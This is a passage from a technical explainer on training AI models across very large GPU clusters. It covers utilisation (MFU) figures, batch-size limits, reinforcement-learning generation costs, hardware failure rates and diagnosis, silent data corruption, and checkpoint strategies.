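Random delays should hurt large clusters more. If each replica has a 0.1% chance of being slow in a given step, about 10% of steps are delayed with 100 replicas and 63% with 1,000. Lin and colleagues did not find that larger jobs lost more, probably because most causes of delay lay in how each job divided its work. But only 3.6% of their jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, so the result may not hold for a cluster of 100,000.

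Each of their jobs also ran on a single type of GPU. SpaceX, by contrast, tried to join its Colossus 1 data centre, which contains several generations of Nvidia chips, with two other sites. According to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the combined cluster ran at about the pace of its slowest hardware, and delays between the sites slowed it further. SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead.

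### Why the batch limits the size of the cluster

Most of these losses would stay constant if the batch grew along with the cluster, since each pipeline would keep the same amount of work. But larger batches bring diminishing returns. A gradient computed from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and adding data makes it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, more data barely improves the step. In a common approximation, a run with batch size B needs

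steps = minimum steps × (1 + C/B)
data = minimum data × (1 + B/C),

where C is the critical batch size. Doubling the batch from C to 2C reduces the number of steps by a quarter and raises the amount of data by half. If twice as many chips complete each step in the same time, the run finishes 25% sooner and costs 50% more chip-hours. The critical size tends to grow as a model improves, so developers often increase the batch during a run.

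A training run can therefore use only a limited number of GPUs. In the DeepSeek-V3 layout, a batch of 34 million tokens leaves one sequence per pipeline at 131,072 GPUs, so it can't be split across more pipelines, and efficiency drops sharply well before that. The limit is less severe for a larger model because each pipeline needs more GPUs and each token needs more computation. Llama 3 405B had an MFU of 43% on 8,192 H100s. When Meta doubled the cluster to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, MFU fell only to 41%, though it was 38% in the stage that used much longer sequences.

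### Published figures and their denominators

Llama 3 and ByteDance's MegaScale system, which reached about 55% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs, both date from 2024. Both used dense models and 16-bit arithmetic. Most recent models use a mixture of experts, and many use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers for part of the work. The table gives Beam's steady speed alongside Nvidia's benchmarks for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. The benchmark percentages are relative to 16-bit peaks of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GB200 and GB300, and twice those rates in 8-bit.

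| Model | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% | – |
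| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 919 | 37% | 18% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 473 | 21% | – |

Switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the GB200 made training 22% faster, but utilisation, measured against the peak for each format, fell from 34% to 21%. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, but only the matrix multiplications could benefit, and the rest of each training step took about as long as before. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats. When engineers switched it to 16-bit alone to look for a fault, the reported MFU rose even though the speed stayed roughly the same.

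For mixed formats, they calculate an effective peak from the time each part would take at its own peak. If half the operations run at 2,500 TFLOP/s and half at 5,000, the effective peak is

1 / (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/5,000) ≈ 3,330 TFLOP/s.

A chip's peak rating can vary even for a single number format. Reflection calculated Beam's 21% utilisation using 2,250 TFLOP/s, the rating of one version of the GB300's chip. With a rating of 2,500 TFLOP/s, the utilisation would be 19%.

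Long sequences also distort the comparison. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on sequences of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, partly because Reflection's count omits attention, which needs more computation as sequences get longer. Nvidia counts attention, and reports that Qwen3-235B ran at 1,150 TFLOP/s per GB300 on sequences of 131,072 tokens, up from 974 on short ones, even though each GPU processed three quarters fewer tokens per second.

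Benchmark results are improving quickly. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Setting a World Record for MoE Pre-Training on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s, about a third more than in March. That is less than 60% faster than the 1,048 TFLOP/s Nvidia reported for the GB200 in March. Nvidia's claim of nearly three times the GB200's speed uses an older GB200 result of 606 TFLOP/s. The same software kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU on 1,024 GPUs, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how it would perform on a cluster a hundred times larger.

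Everyday training is less efficient than these tests. Nvidia used hardware counters to measure utilisation across 54.8 million GPU-hours. Language-model training averaged 17.2%, and the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40%. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI's MFU was about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs, and quoted a researcher at a rival who said most competitors struggle to pass 40%. The 11% probably includes GPUs that sat idle between experiments, so it is not a good estimate of the efficiency of a single large run.

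### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model generates many responses to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Generation takes up most of each cycle. *RollPacker* (2025) measured about 70% of the time for generation, 5 to 13% for scoring and 21 to 23% for training. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured 62% for generation (1,946 of 3,135 seconds) in a test with a 14-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

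Generation uses chips inefficiently because a model produces a response one token at a time. In pretraining, a GPU fetches a parameter from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. When it generates one token of one response, it fetches a two-byte parameter and performs only two operations with it, or one operation per byte. Handling 100 responses together raises the ratio to about 100 operations per byte, but Meta found that a GB200 needs about 1,500 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

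Responses also differ greatly in length. In *RollPacker*'s measurements, three quarters were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. GPU activity peaked near 80% and then fell to zero on one GPU after another as the short responses finished. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that, in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all GPU time. Better scheduling recovers some of this lost time. *TAILROLL*'s method shortened generation by 34% and the whole cycle by 22%.

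Another remedy is to run the two stages at the same time. For Beam, Reflection divided about 10,500 GB300s into separate groups for generation and training, with 3.9 to 5.4 generating GPUs for every training GPU. The training group used responses as they arrived, including some from a slightly older version of the model. About four fifths of the chips in such a cluster never compute a gradient. If the rest trained at an MFU of 20%, the MFU of the whole cluster would be 4%, even though generation is essential to the run. An estimate of the compute used in a reinforcement-learning run has to count generation separately, at about 2 operations per active parameter per token instead of the 6 for training.

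### From peak rate to useful compute

For pretraining, the computation that ends up in the model is

useful compute = peak rate × MFU × effective training time × duration.

An MFU of 40% and an effective training time of 80% yield 32% of the peak. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports the 80% figure for Meta's fault-tolerant system at about that scale. The peak rate and the MFU must refer to the same number format. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use 8-bit peaks, so a run with an MFU of 40% against the 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of its H100-equivalent capacity.

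Rearranging the formula gives the amount of hardware a run needs. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's required operations by MFU and effective training time, and finds that a design that is initially better per operation can lose that advantage once the comparison includes idle hardware. Needing fewer operations can also make up for a low MFU. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have a low MFU, but Beam, one such model, needs only a twentieth of the operations per token of a dense model with as many parameters.

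With Reflection's figures of 18% and 77%, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam's pretraining. Multiplying 6 by the numbers of active parameters and training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the two methods agree to within 10%. A gigawatt of IT power could supply roughly 550,000 GB200s, with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, they would deliver 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 32% of peak, but only 1.6 × 10^27 at Beam's 14% (18% × 77%).

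## Why long training runs are interrupted

Beam's effective training time was 77%, so its 6,144 GPUs added nothing to the finished model for almost a quarter of the run. Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Most of the remaining lost time came from 103 interruptions, one about every 4.7 hours. A synchronous run stops when any of its chips stops, so runs with more chips are interrupted more often.

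### From one chip to 100,000

Suppose each chip fails at random, independently of the others, once every m days on average. Then N chips together have N/m failures a day, and the mean time between failures of the whole run is

mean time between failures = m / N.

The chance of running for t days without a failure is e^(−tN/m).

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 3,480 GPU-days, or one every 9.5 years for a single GPU. The table applies the formula to that rate.

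| GPUs | Mean time between failures | Chance of a day without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 years | 99.97% |
| 8 | 1.2 years | 99.8% |
| 1,024 | 3.4 days | 74% |
| 16,384 | 5.1 hours | 0.9% |
| 32,768 | 2.5 hours | 0.008% |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | practically zero |

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters of A100 GPUs. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours, so using 128 times as many GPUs shortened the interval by a factor of 145. The trend held up to about 4,000 GPUs. The absolute figures are less certain, because the failure rate calculated from all jobs above 128 GPUs implies about 29 hours at 1,024 GPUs rather than 7.9.

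Real failures are not fully independent. The average number of faults still grows with the number of chips, but linked faults come in bunches. Ten servers that lose power together stop a run once instead of ten times. Beam's interruptions, however, look close to random in time. The run crashed again 19 times during the roughly 50 minutes it needed to regain speed after a restart, and random failures averaging one every 4.7 hours would have caused about 17 such crashes.

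### How often large runs fail

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from that rate to a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes at 600,000. An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, was interrupted far more often relative to the size of its cluster. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), it needed more than 105 restarts on 992 A100s, one every 14 hours.

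The table converts several rates to the same unit and projects each to 100,000 GPUs. The ByteDance rows use incident counts for two production runs reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and exclude restarts for planned changes to code or data.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day | Implied interval at 100,000 GPUs |
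|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,000 A100 | 6.5 | 18 min |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,000 A100 | 2.3 | 49 min |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 3.8 | 30 min |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 50 min |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 Hopper | 1.4 | about 80 min |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 Hopper | 2.6 | about 45 min |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 6.6 | 17 min |

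The rates differ partly because operators counted different things. Reflection included every recovery, even from software problems such as expired login credentials. For its research clusters, Meta counted only jobs that ended because a server failed or that ended soon after a serious hardware warning. Rates also change over time at a single site. At Meta's larger research cluster, they ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over a year, as a driver bug and then a batch of bad network links came and went.

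Salpekar and colleagues report an interruption every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but scaling their own 32,000-GPU rate linearly gives one every 50 minutes. Eighteen minutes would require about 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate they measured. They do not explain the difference, and they call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. It may come from the older rate of 6.5 measured on Meta's larger research cluster, which gives 18 minutes for 98,304 GPUs, the size of their largest test. A larger cluster could also have more failures per server because it needs more network equipment. But switches and cables caused only 5% of interruptions at 32,000 GPUs, so the extra equipment is unlikely to explain a near tripling.

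If each restart takes ten minutes, an interval of 18 minutes between failures leaves 44% of the time for training, while one of 50 minutes leaves 80%. A gigawatt of IT power can supply roughly 550,000 GB200s. A run using all of them would fail every nine minutes at the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and about every three minutes at the higher rate.

### What breaks

Meta classified 678 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job, a little over 70 days' worth at the average rate.

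| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
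| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked beside each GPU's processor, and PCIe is the standard connection between a server's components. Many of the PCIe failures came from a firmware bug that locked solid-state drives into read-only mode. Meta attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The causes that are clearly hardware faults add up to only 65%, so Meta must also have counted some ambiguous causes, such as timeouts or reboots, as hardware.

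Memory became the leading cause mainly because Meta reduced interruptions from other causes. Memory caused 17% of Llama 3's interruptions, or about 0.65 per 1,000 servers per day, and about 0.53 in the later job. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause, but Meta fixed particular faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. But newer GPUs also have more memory that can fail. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 gigabytes, while the extra capacity would explain a factor of 2.4.

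Estimates of network failures vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation in which each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs loses its first link in under half an hour. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba measured a much lower rate, with 0.057% of such links failing per month, or one failure per link every 146 years. With 100,000 links, that is one failure about every 13 hours. Meta's data give a similar rate. Its training was interrupted every 50 minutes on average, and network failures caused 5.3% of the interruptions, or one about every 16 hours.

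A failure often leaves the hardware usable. Temporary network faults and contained memory errors can end a training process without permanently disabling the GPU. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures. Kim and colleagues cite a 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes could fix 73% of failures.

### When a fault affects a whole rack

Nvidia's 72-GPU racks put more hardware at risk from a single fault. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack as 18 compute trays of four GPUs each, plus nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Every GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, so a broken switch chip affects all 72 GPUs.

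Reflection trained Beam on these racks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the switches caused most faults in the links between GPUs. A larger fault took down several racks during reinforcement learning, and several power failures made the whole fleet unusable. Individual servers also crashed without warning, mostly because of power faults.

Reflection used 16 of the 18 compute trays in each rack for its main training job. The other two ran less important work and stood by as replacements, which kept 11% of the GPUs out of the main run. A replacement tray had to be in the same rack to use that rack's fast links. ByteDance's older servers do not have this constraint, so one pool of spares can serve the whole cluster. For a job on 1,024 servers, ByteDance calculated that four spares would cover 99% of cases, assuming that servers fail independently.

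Beam's failure rate per GPU was higher than those for Llama 3 and ByteDance, but one run cannot show whether 72-GPU racks are less reliable. Reflection found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own training software. The hardware was also new, and Wan and colleagues note that diagnostic tools often lag behind new GPUs.

### Finding the fault

Some failures produce a clear signal that monitoring software can detect. The operators of the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) relied mainly on numeric error codes from Nvidia's driver, which cover memory errors, failed links between GPUs and GPUs that drop out. ByteDance checks its servers every few seconds and can detect a missing GPU in 10 seconds or a crashed network card in 30. Without these checks, it would have to wait about ten minutes for a timeout.

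Hangs are harder to diagnose. One GPU stops, the others wait for it, and the job logs nothing until a time limit expires. At ByteDance, hangs accounted for 9.9% of about 55,000 incidents over three months, and the limit could be 30 or 60 minutes. The timeout error then appears on a GPU that was waiting, which may be healthy. In an example from Kokolis and colleagues, one GPU never joins an all-reduce because it is stuck loading data, and the other GPUs report what looks like a network problem.

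Meta finds the source of a stall with wait-for graphs, which record which GPUs each GPU is waiting for. Suppose a group of GPUs has started an all-reduce and is waiting for GPU 7. GPU 7 has not joined because it needs data from GPU 12, which has frozen. The timeouts appear in the first group, but following the chain leads to GPU 12.

A program collects communication records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. It builds a graph of the communication operations to find those that block the whole job. For each of these, it builds a second graph of the GPUs involved and separates those that never joined the operation from those that joined but made no progress. The GPUs at the end of the chain are the suspected cause. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

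To test the program, Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs each. The program identified the correct server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the rest. All of these failures made the job hang, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program locates faults that only slow a job or corrupt its numbers.

A slow machine delays every other machine, so overall speed does not reveal which one is at fault. Meta looks for GPUs that spend unusually little time in communication, because the slow GPU joins each all-reduce last and spends the least time there. Finding it quickly is worthwhile because slowdowns can persist; *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for those caused by network congestion.

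ByteDance's software compares what each process is doing at the same moment. Most healthy machines should be running the same functions, so those that differ may be faulty. For a slow job, the software repeats the comparison every 10 seconds for five rounds and picks the group of machines with the most outliers. It then removes the whole group, typically eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. Removing a few healthy machines from a cluster of 1,200 wastes less computing time than leaving the entire cluster idle during a longer search.

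The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The model's developers therefore excluded these machines before starting large runs.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong numbers without raising an error. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in one expert of one layer. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

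The 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors or silent corruption came from seven of roughly 4,000 servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days, which probably let faulty servers cause more errors. If Meta had been able to remove each server after its first fault, it would have avoided 30 of the 37 interruptions.

Synchronous training spreads these errors and can hide their origin. If one replica computes a wrong gradient, all-reduce passes the error to the others. Every replica then applies the same wrong update, so the copies of the model still match. An error that occurs while one replica applies the update, however, makes its copy differ from the rest.

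Hash checks can catch such differences. A hash is a short number calculated from a block of data, and identical copies have identical hashes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, says that hash checks mainly caught GPUs whose arithmetic circuits made errors. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory but not these circuits. One defective machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers passing through those models were smaller.

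Known cases of silent corruption are frequent enough to affect any long run. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The 37 interruptions in Meta's later job averaged about one every two days. All these figures exclude undetected errors.

Experiments suggest that less visible errors can be more harmful. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped random bits in 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Most errors in the forward pass caused a large jump in the model's prediction error that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly attention relates one token to another, caused the largest lasting damage but only small jumps, so an alarm based on sudden jumps could easily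 miss them.

The damage from flipping a bit in a gradient depended mostly on the gradient's size. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, some bits store an exponent, and flipping one of them multiplies or divides the number by a power of two. Flipping one particular exponent bit multiplies a gradient of about 0.000001 by 65,536, turning it into about 0.06. Flipping the same bit in a gradient of 0.001 divides it by 65,536, which does little harm. Xia and colleagues therefore scale gradients up during the backward pass. They also compute the queries and keys twice and monitor the other calculations for unusual changes in size. Together these measures slow training by 2 to 7%.

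Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tried a simpler remedy on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They detected suspicious updates and repeated the latest step, which worked well for the intermittent faults they simulated. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and artificial errors may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises earlier software studies for using hypothetical error patterns, and instead simulates faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU.

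Engineers can find the defective machine by running the same calculation repeatedly and comparing the results. This does not work with ordinary training, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. Meta built a deterministic version of training that runs on a single server. It fixes the data for every step, turns off certain attention optimisations and forces the software to use the same algorithms each time. Healthy servers should produce exactly the same checkpoint after a set number of steps, so any difference points to a server that sometimes computes wrongly.

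A faulty server can pass such a test because some faults appear only with particular data or under heavy load. Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of the faulty machines at ByteDance, and one search took more than eight hours of stress testing. As a last resort, ByteDance repeats part of the real training job on small groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 produces an error. They then regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing their numbers by six. This time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, so the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups.

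This method assumes that one machine is faulty and that the error reappears in both rounds. ByteDance needed it for only 1.23% of failures in its large jobs, but numerical faults took far longer to resolve than most other faults. Once its system had located the source, restarting the job took an average of 71 minutes after an invalid numerical result, compared with 93 seconds after an ordinary GPU software error.

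## Checkpointing: saving and restoring the state of a run

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work a run has to repeat after a failure, but each save can hold up training. Restarting the cluster also takes time, and at 100,000 GPUs it takes far longer than saving checkpoints and repeating lost work combined.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint consists mostly of the model's parameters, also called weights, and the numbers that the update rule keeps for each of them. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 14 bytes per parameter for a common set-up. The chips compute with 16-bit weights, but the update rule, usually Adam, changes a 32-bit copy because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. The table gives the checkpoint size for a model with two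 trillion parameters.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at two trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 4 TB |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 8 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 8 TB |
| Running average of its square | 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 28 TB |

Gradients also take up memory during training, but a checkpoint can leave them out because each step computes new ones. Some runs save even less. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, checkpoints of a 102-billion-parameter model took up about 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. The software probably left out the 16-bit weights, which a run can recreate by rounding the 32-bit ones.

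All replicas hold the same weights and averages, so only one replica has to save them. In Meta's largest test, a replica had 8,192 GPUs. If they split the 28 TB evenly, each GPU saves about 3.4 GB.

A checkpoint also records the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the run's position in the training data. These take little space, but without the position a restarted run would skip or repeat some text. Each replica has its own position, so Meta writes all the positions to one small file at every step, but saves the weights and averages only every 100 steps.

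### Saving and restoring

In a typical save, each GPU copies its part of the state to its server's main memory, and the server writes it to shared storage. When all the servers have finished, a coordinating process marks the checkpoint as complete. A restarted run ignores checkpoints without this mark, since they could combine parts from different steps.

The simplest method is a blocking save, in which training stops until the data has reached storage. Wan and colleagues measured pauses of 7 to 13 seconds when saving models with 70 billion and 256 billion parameters this way. Doing so at every step cut training to about 40% of its normal speed.

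An asynchronous save writes to storage in the background, so training waits only for the copy to main memory. Even that copy can overlap with computing, because the GPUs only read the weights while they compute predictions and gradients, and don't change them until the update at the end of the step. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) and ByteDance's production system both copy the state during this time. If the copy is not finished when the update is due, the update waits. ByteDance reduced the pause to between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds, and saving at every step slowed training by less than 0.9%.

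The ByteDance test ran on up to 16,384 GPUs, so each GPU had little data to save. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 256-billion-parameter model split across that many GPUs needs only about 0.2 GB per GPU. According to *DataStates-LLM*, conventional asynchronous designs that allocate new memory for each checkpoint can be slower than blocking saves.

To restore a run, the cluster starts new training processes, connects them and finds the newest complete checkpoint. Each GPU then loads its part of the state, the data loader returns to the saved position, and training repeats the lost steps.

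Loading can take much longer than saving. On the 504-GPU cluster, saves took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. GPU activity and power draw dipped briefly during each save. Loading after a restart took 33 minutes on average. Each server read about 200 GB, ten times what it wrote in a save, because it also loaded training data.

Saves averaged 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed, and loads averaged 22% of its maximum read speed. Nearly all the servers sent their data at once, so a typical write request took two seconds, 93% of it in a queue. Loading slowed towards the end in all 20 restarts the operators analysed, probably because a few servers finished late. A faster network would therefore not have shortened restarts much.

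### Copies in memory

Many newer systems keep recent checkpoints in the servers' main memory, so most recoveries don't need remote storage. A checkpoint held in a server's own memory survives a software crash but not the loss of the server, so these systems also send a copy to another machine.

When ByteDance's software repairs a run, it often removes a whole group of machines at once, so a backup inside the group would be lost with the original. Each GPU therefore sends its backup to a machine outside all of its own parallel groups, using gaps in the training traffic. Keeping these backups in memory also makes the run less dependent on the storage service, whose errors caused 2% of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months.

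Google Cloud offers a similar system with three tiers: the server's own memory, the memory of a different group of machines, and cloud storage. Google reports a restore time of under a minute on thousands of servers. Each restarted server fetches its data from the fastest source available, according to MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing*.

TierCheck also has three tiers, each for a different kind of failure. After a software crash, each server restores its state from the copy in its own memory. A replacement for a failed server gets its copy from a neighbour in the same rack. If the whole rack loses power, the run loads a checkpoint from remote storage.

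Sending the full state to all three tiers at every step would take too long. In most of their tests, Han and colleagues saved the full state every 50 steps and recorded only the gradients in between. They compressed the gradients by keeping roughly the largest 1% of the values in each large array and rounding small arrays to 8 bits. To recover, TierCheck loads the last full state and applies the recorded gradients to it, without computing them again. Replaying 100 steps this way took 16.6 seconds, compared with 239 seconds to run them again.

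With 20-billion-parameter models, TierCheck recovered in about 9 seconds after a software failure, 18 after a server failure and 24 to 26 after a rack failure. Three earlier systems took 33 to 64 seconds, although Han and colleagues had to rebuild one of them from its published description. These times cover only loading the state and regaining lost steps, not finding a replacement server or reconnecting the network. TierCheck also slowed training more than ByteDance's system did. Saving at every step added 11 to 15% to the training time of 40-billion-parameter models.

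All of these tests used 16 GPUs. A 40-billion-parameter model then puts 35 GB of state on each GPU, about ten times as much as in the two-trillion-parameter example, so the higher overhead is unsurprising. Han and colleagues expect saves to be easier on larger clusters, where each GPU holds less of the state, but four servers are too few to test how well thousands would coordinate. Keeping the backup in the same rack is also riskier with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where one fault can affect every GPU.

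The compression has been tested less thoroughly than the speed. It discards most gradient values, so the restored model only approximates the one that was lost. Han and colleagues tested the effect on a model with 124 million parameters, interrupting it about every 3,000 steps. Its final prediction error was slightly lower than in an uninterrupted run. This is reassuring for a small model, but a frontier run on 100,000 GPUs could have thousands of recoveries.

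### Restoring onto a different number of chips

A run sometimes has to continue on fewer GPUs, for example when no spare is available. It may also need a different layout across GPUs to train on longer texts. In either case, a checkpoint that stores one file per GPU no longer matches the new setup.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) describes how ByteDance loads a checkpoint on a different number of GPUs from the number that saved it. Each checkpoint includes an index that records which part of the model each stored piece contains. Suppose eight GPUs each saved 3,000 rows of a 24,000-row array, and six GPUs now have to load 4,000 rows each. The second GPU needs rows 4,001 to 8,000, so it reads the last 2,000 rows of the second piece and the first 2,000 rows of the third.

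Before this, ByteDance ran a separate job that read the whole checkpoint, rearranged it and wrote it back to storage. The job took an average of 31 minutes when a training run had to resume. Over six months, the company changed the layout of checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model to another stage of training and 19,844 times to evaluate a model.

### How often to save

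In 1974, J. W. Young published a simple formula for the best interval between saves. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined the formula, which engineers now call the Young-Daly rule.

Suppose each save holds up training for C seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and failures are M seconds apart on average. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure can strike at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 seconds of work, and this happens once every M seconds. The share of time lost is

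loss = C/T + T/(2M).

Recovery adds R/M, where R is the time to restart the cluster, but this term does not depend on T. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM).

For a save cost of 10 seconds and a failure every 18 minutes, or 1,080 seconds, the best interval is

T = √(2 × 10 × 1,080) ≈ 147 seconds.

Saving then takes 10/147 of the time, or 6.8%, and repeated work takes 147/2,160, also 6.8%. The two losses are always equal at the best interval.

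Writing 28 TB to remote storage every 147 seconds would require a sustained write speed of 190 GB per second. The 504-GPU cluster averaged 40 GB per second during its saves. Keeping checkpoints in memory makes frequent saves practical, with an occasional checkpoint in remote storage as a fallback.

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that C in the interval formula includes only the time a save pauses training. With ByteDance's pause of 0.04 seconds and one failure every 18 minutes, the formula gives an interval of about 9 seconds. A step in Meta's largest run took about 20 seconds, so saving at every step would be best. Each failure would then destroy about half a step of work on average, or 0.9% of the time.

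The background part of a save matters too, because a run cannot restart from a checkpoint until the save is complete. In *ByteCheckpoint*, saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs to remote storage took 200 seconds on average. If a run relied on such checkpoints, each failure would force it to repeat another 200 seconds of work. With failures every 18 minutes, this extra work would take up 19% of the time, even if the GPUs never paused for a save.

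The exact interval between saves matters less than the formula might suggest. Runs on the 504-GPU cluster ended abnormally about every 56 hours, and a save took about 18 seconds in the main stage of training. The formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes for these figures. The operators saved every 134 minutes, which by the formula raised the time lost from 1.3% to 2.2%. The 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each, close to half the 2.2-hour interval, as the derivation assumes. However, the average was lowered by some runs that operators stopped themselves shortly after a save.

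*Boost Training Goodput* (Li and Gaffney, 2026) introduces continuous checkpointing for Google's training software to replace fixed intervals, because a suitable frequency is hard to choose in advance.

Errors that go unnoticed for a while, such as silent data corruption, complicate the choice. If the run saves again before anyone detects the error, the newest checkpoint may contain it. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one checkpoint. This takes a lot of storage. On the 504-GPU cluster, storage use grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly because of accumulated checkpoints.

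### Recovery at 98,000 GPUs

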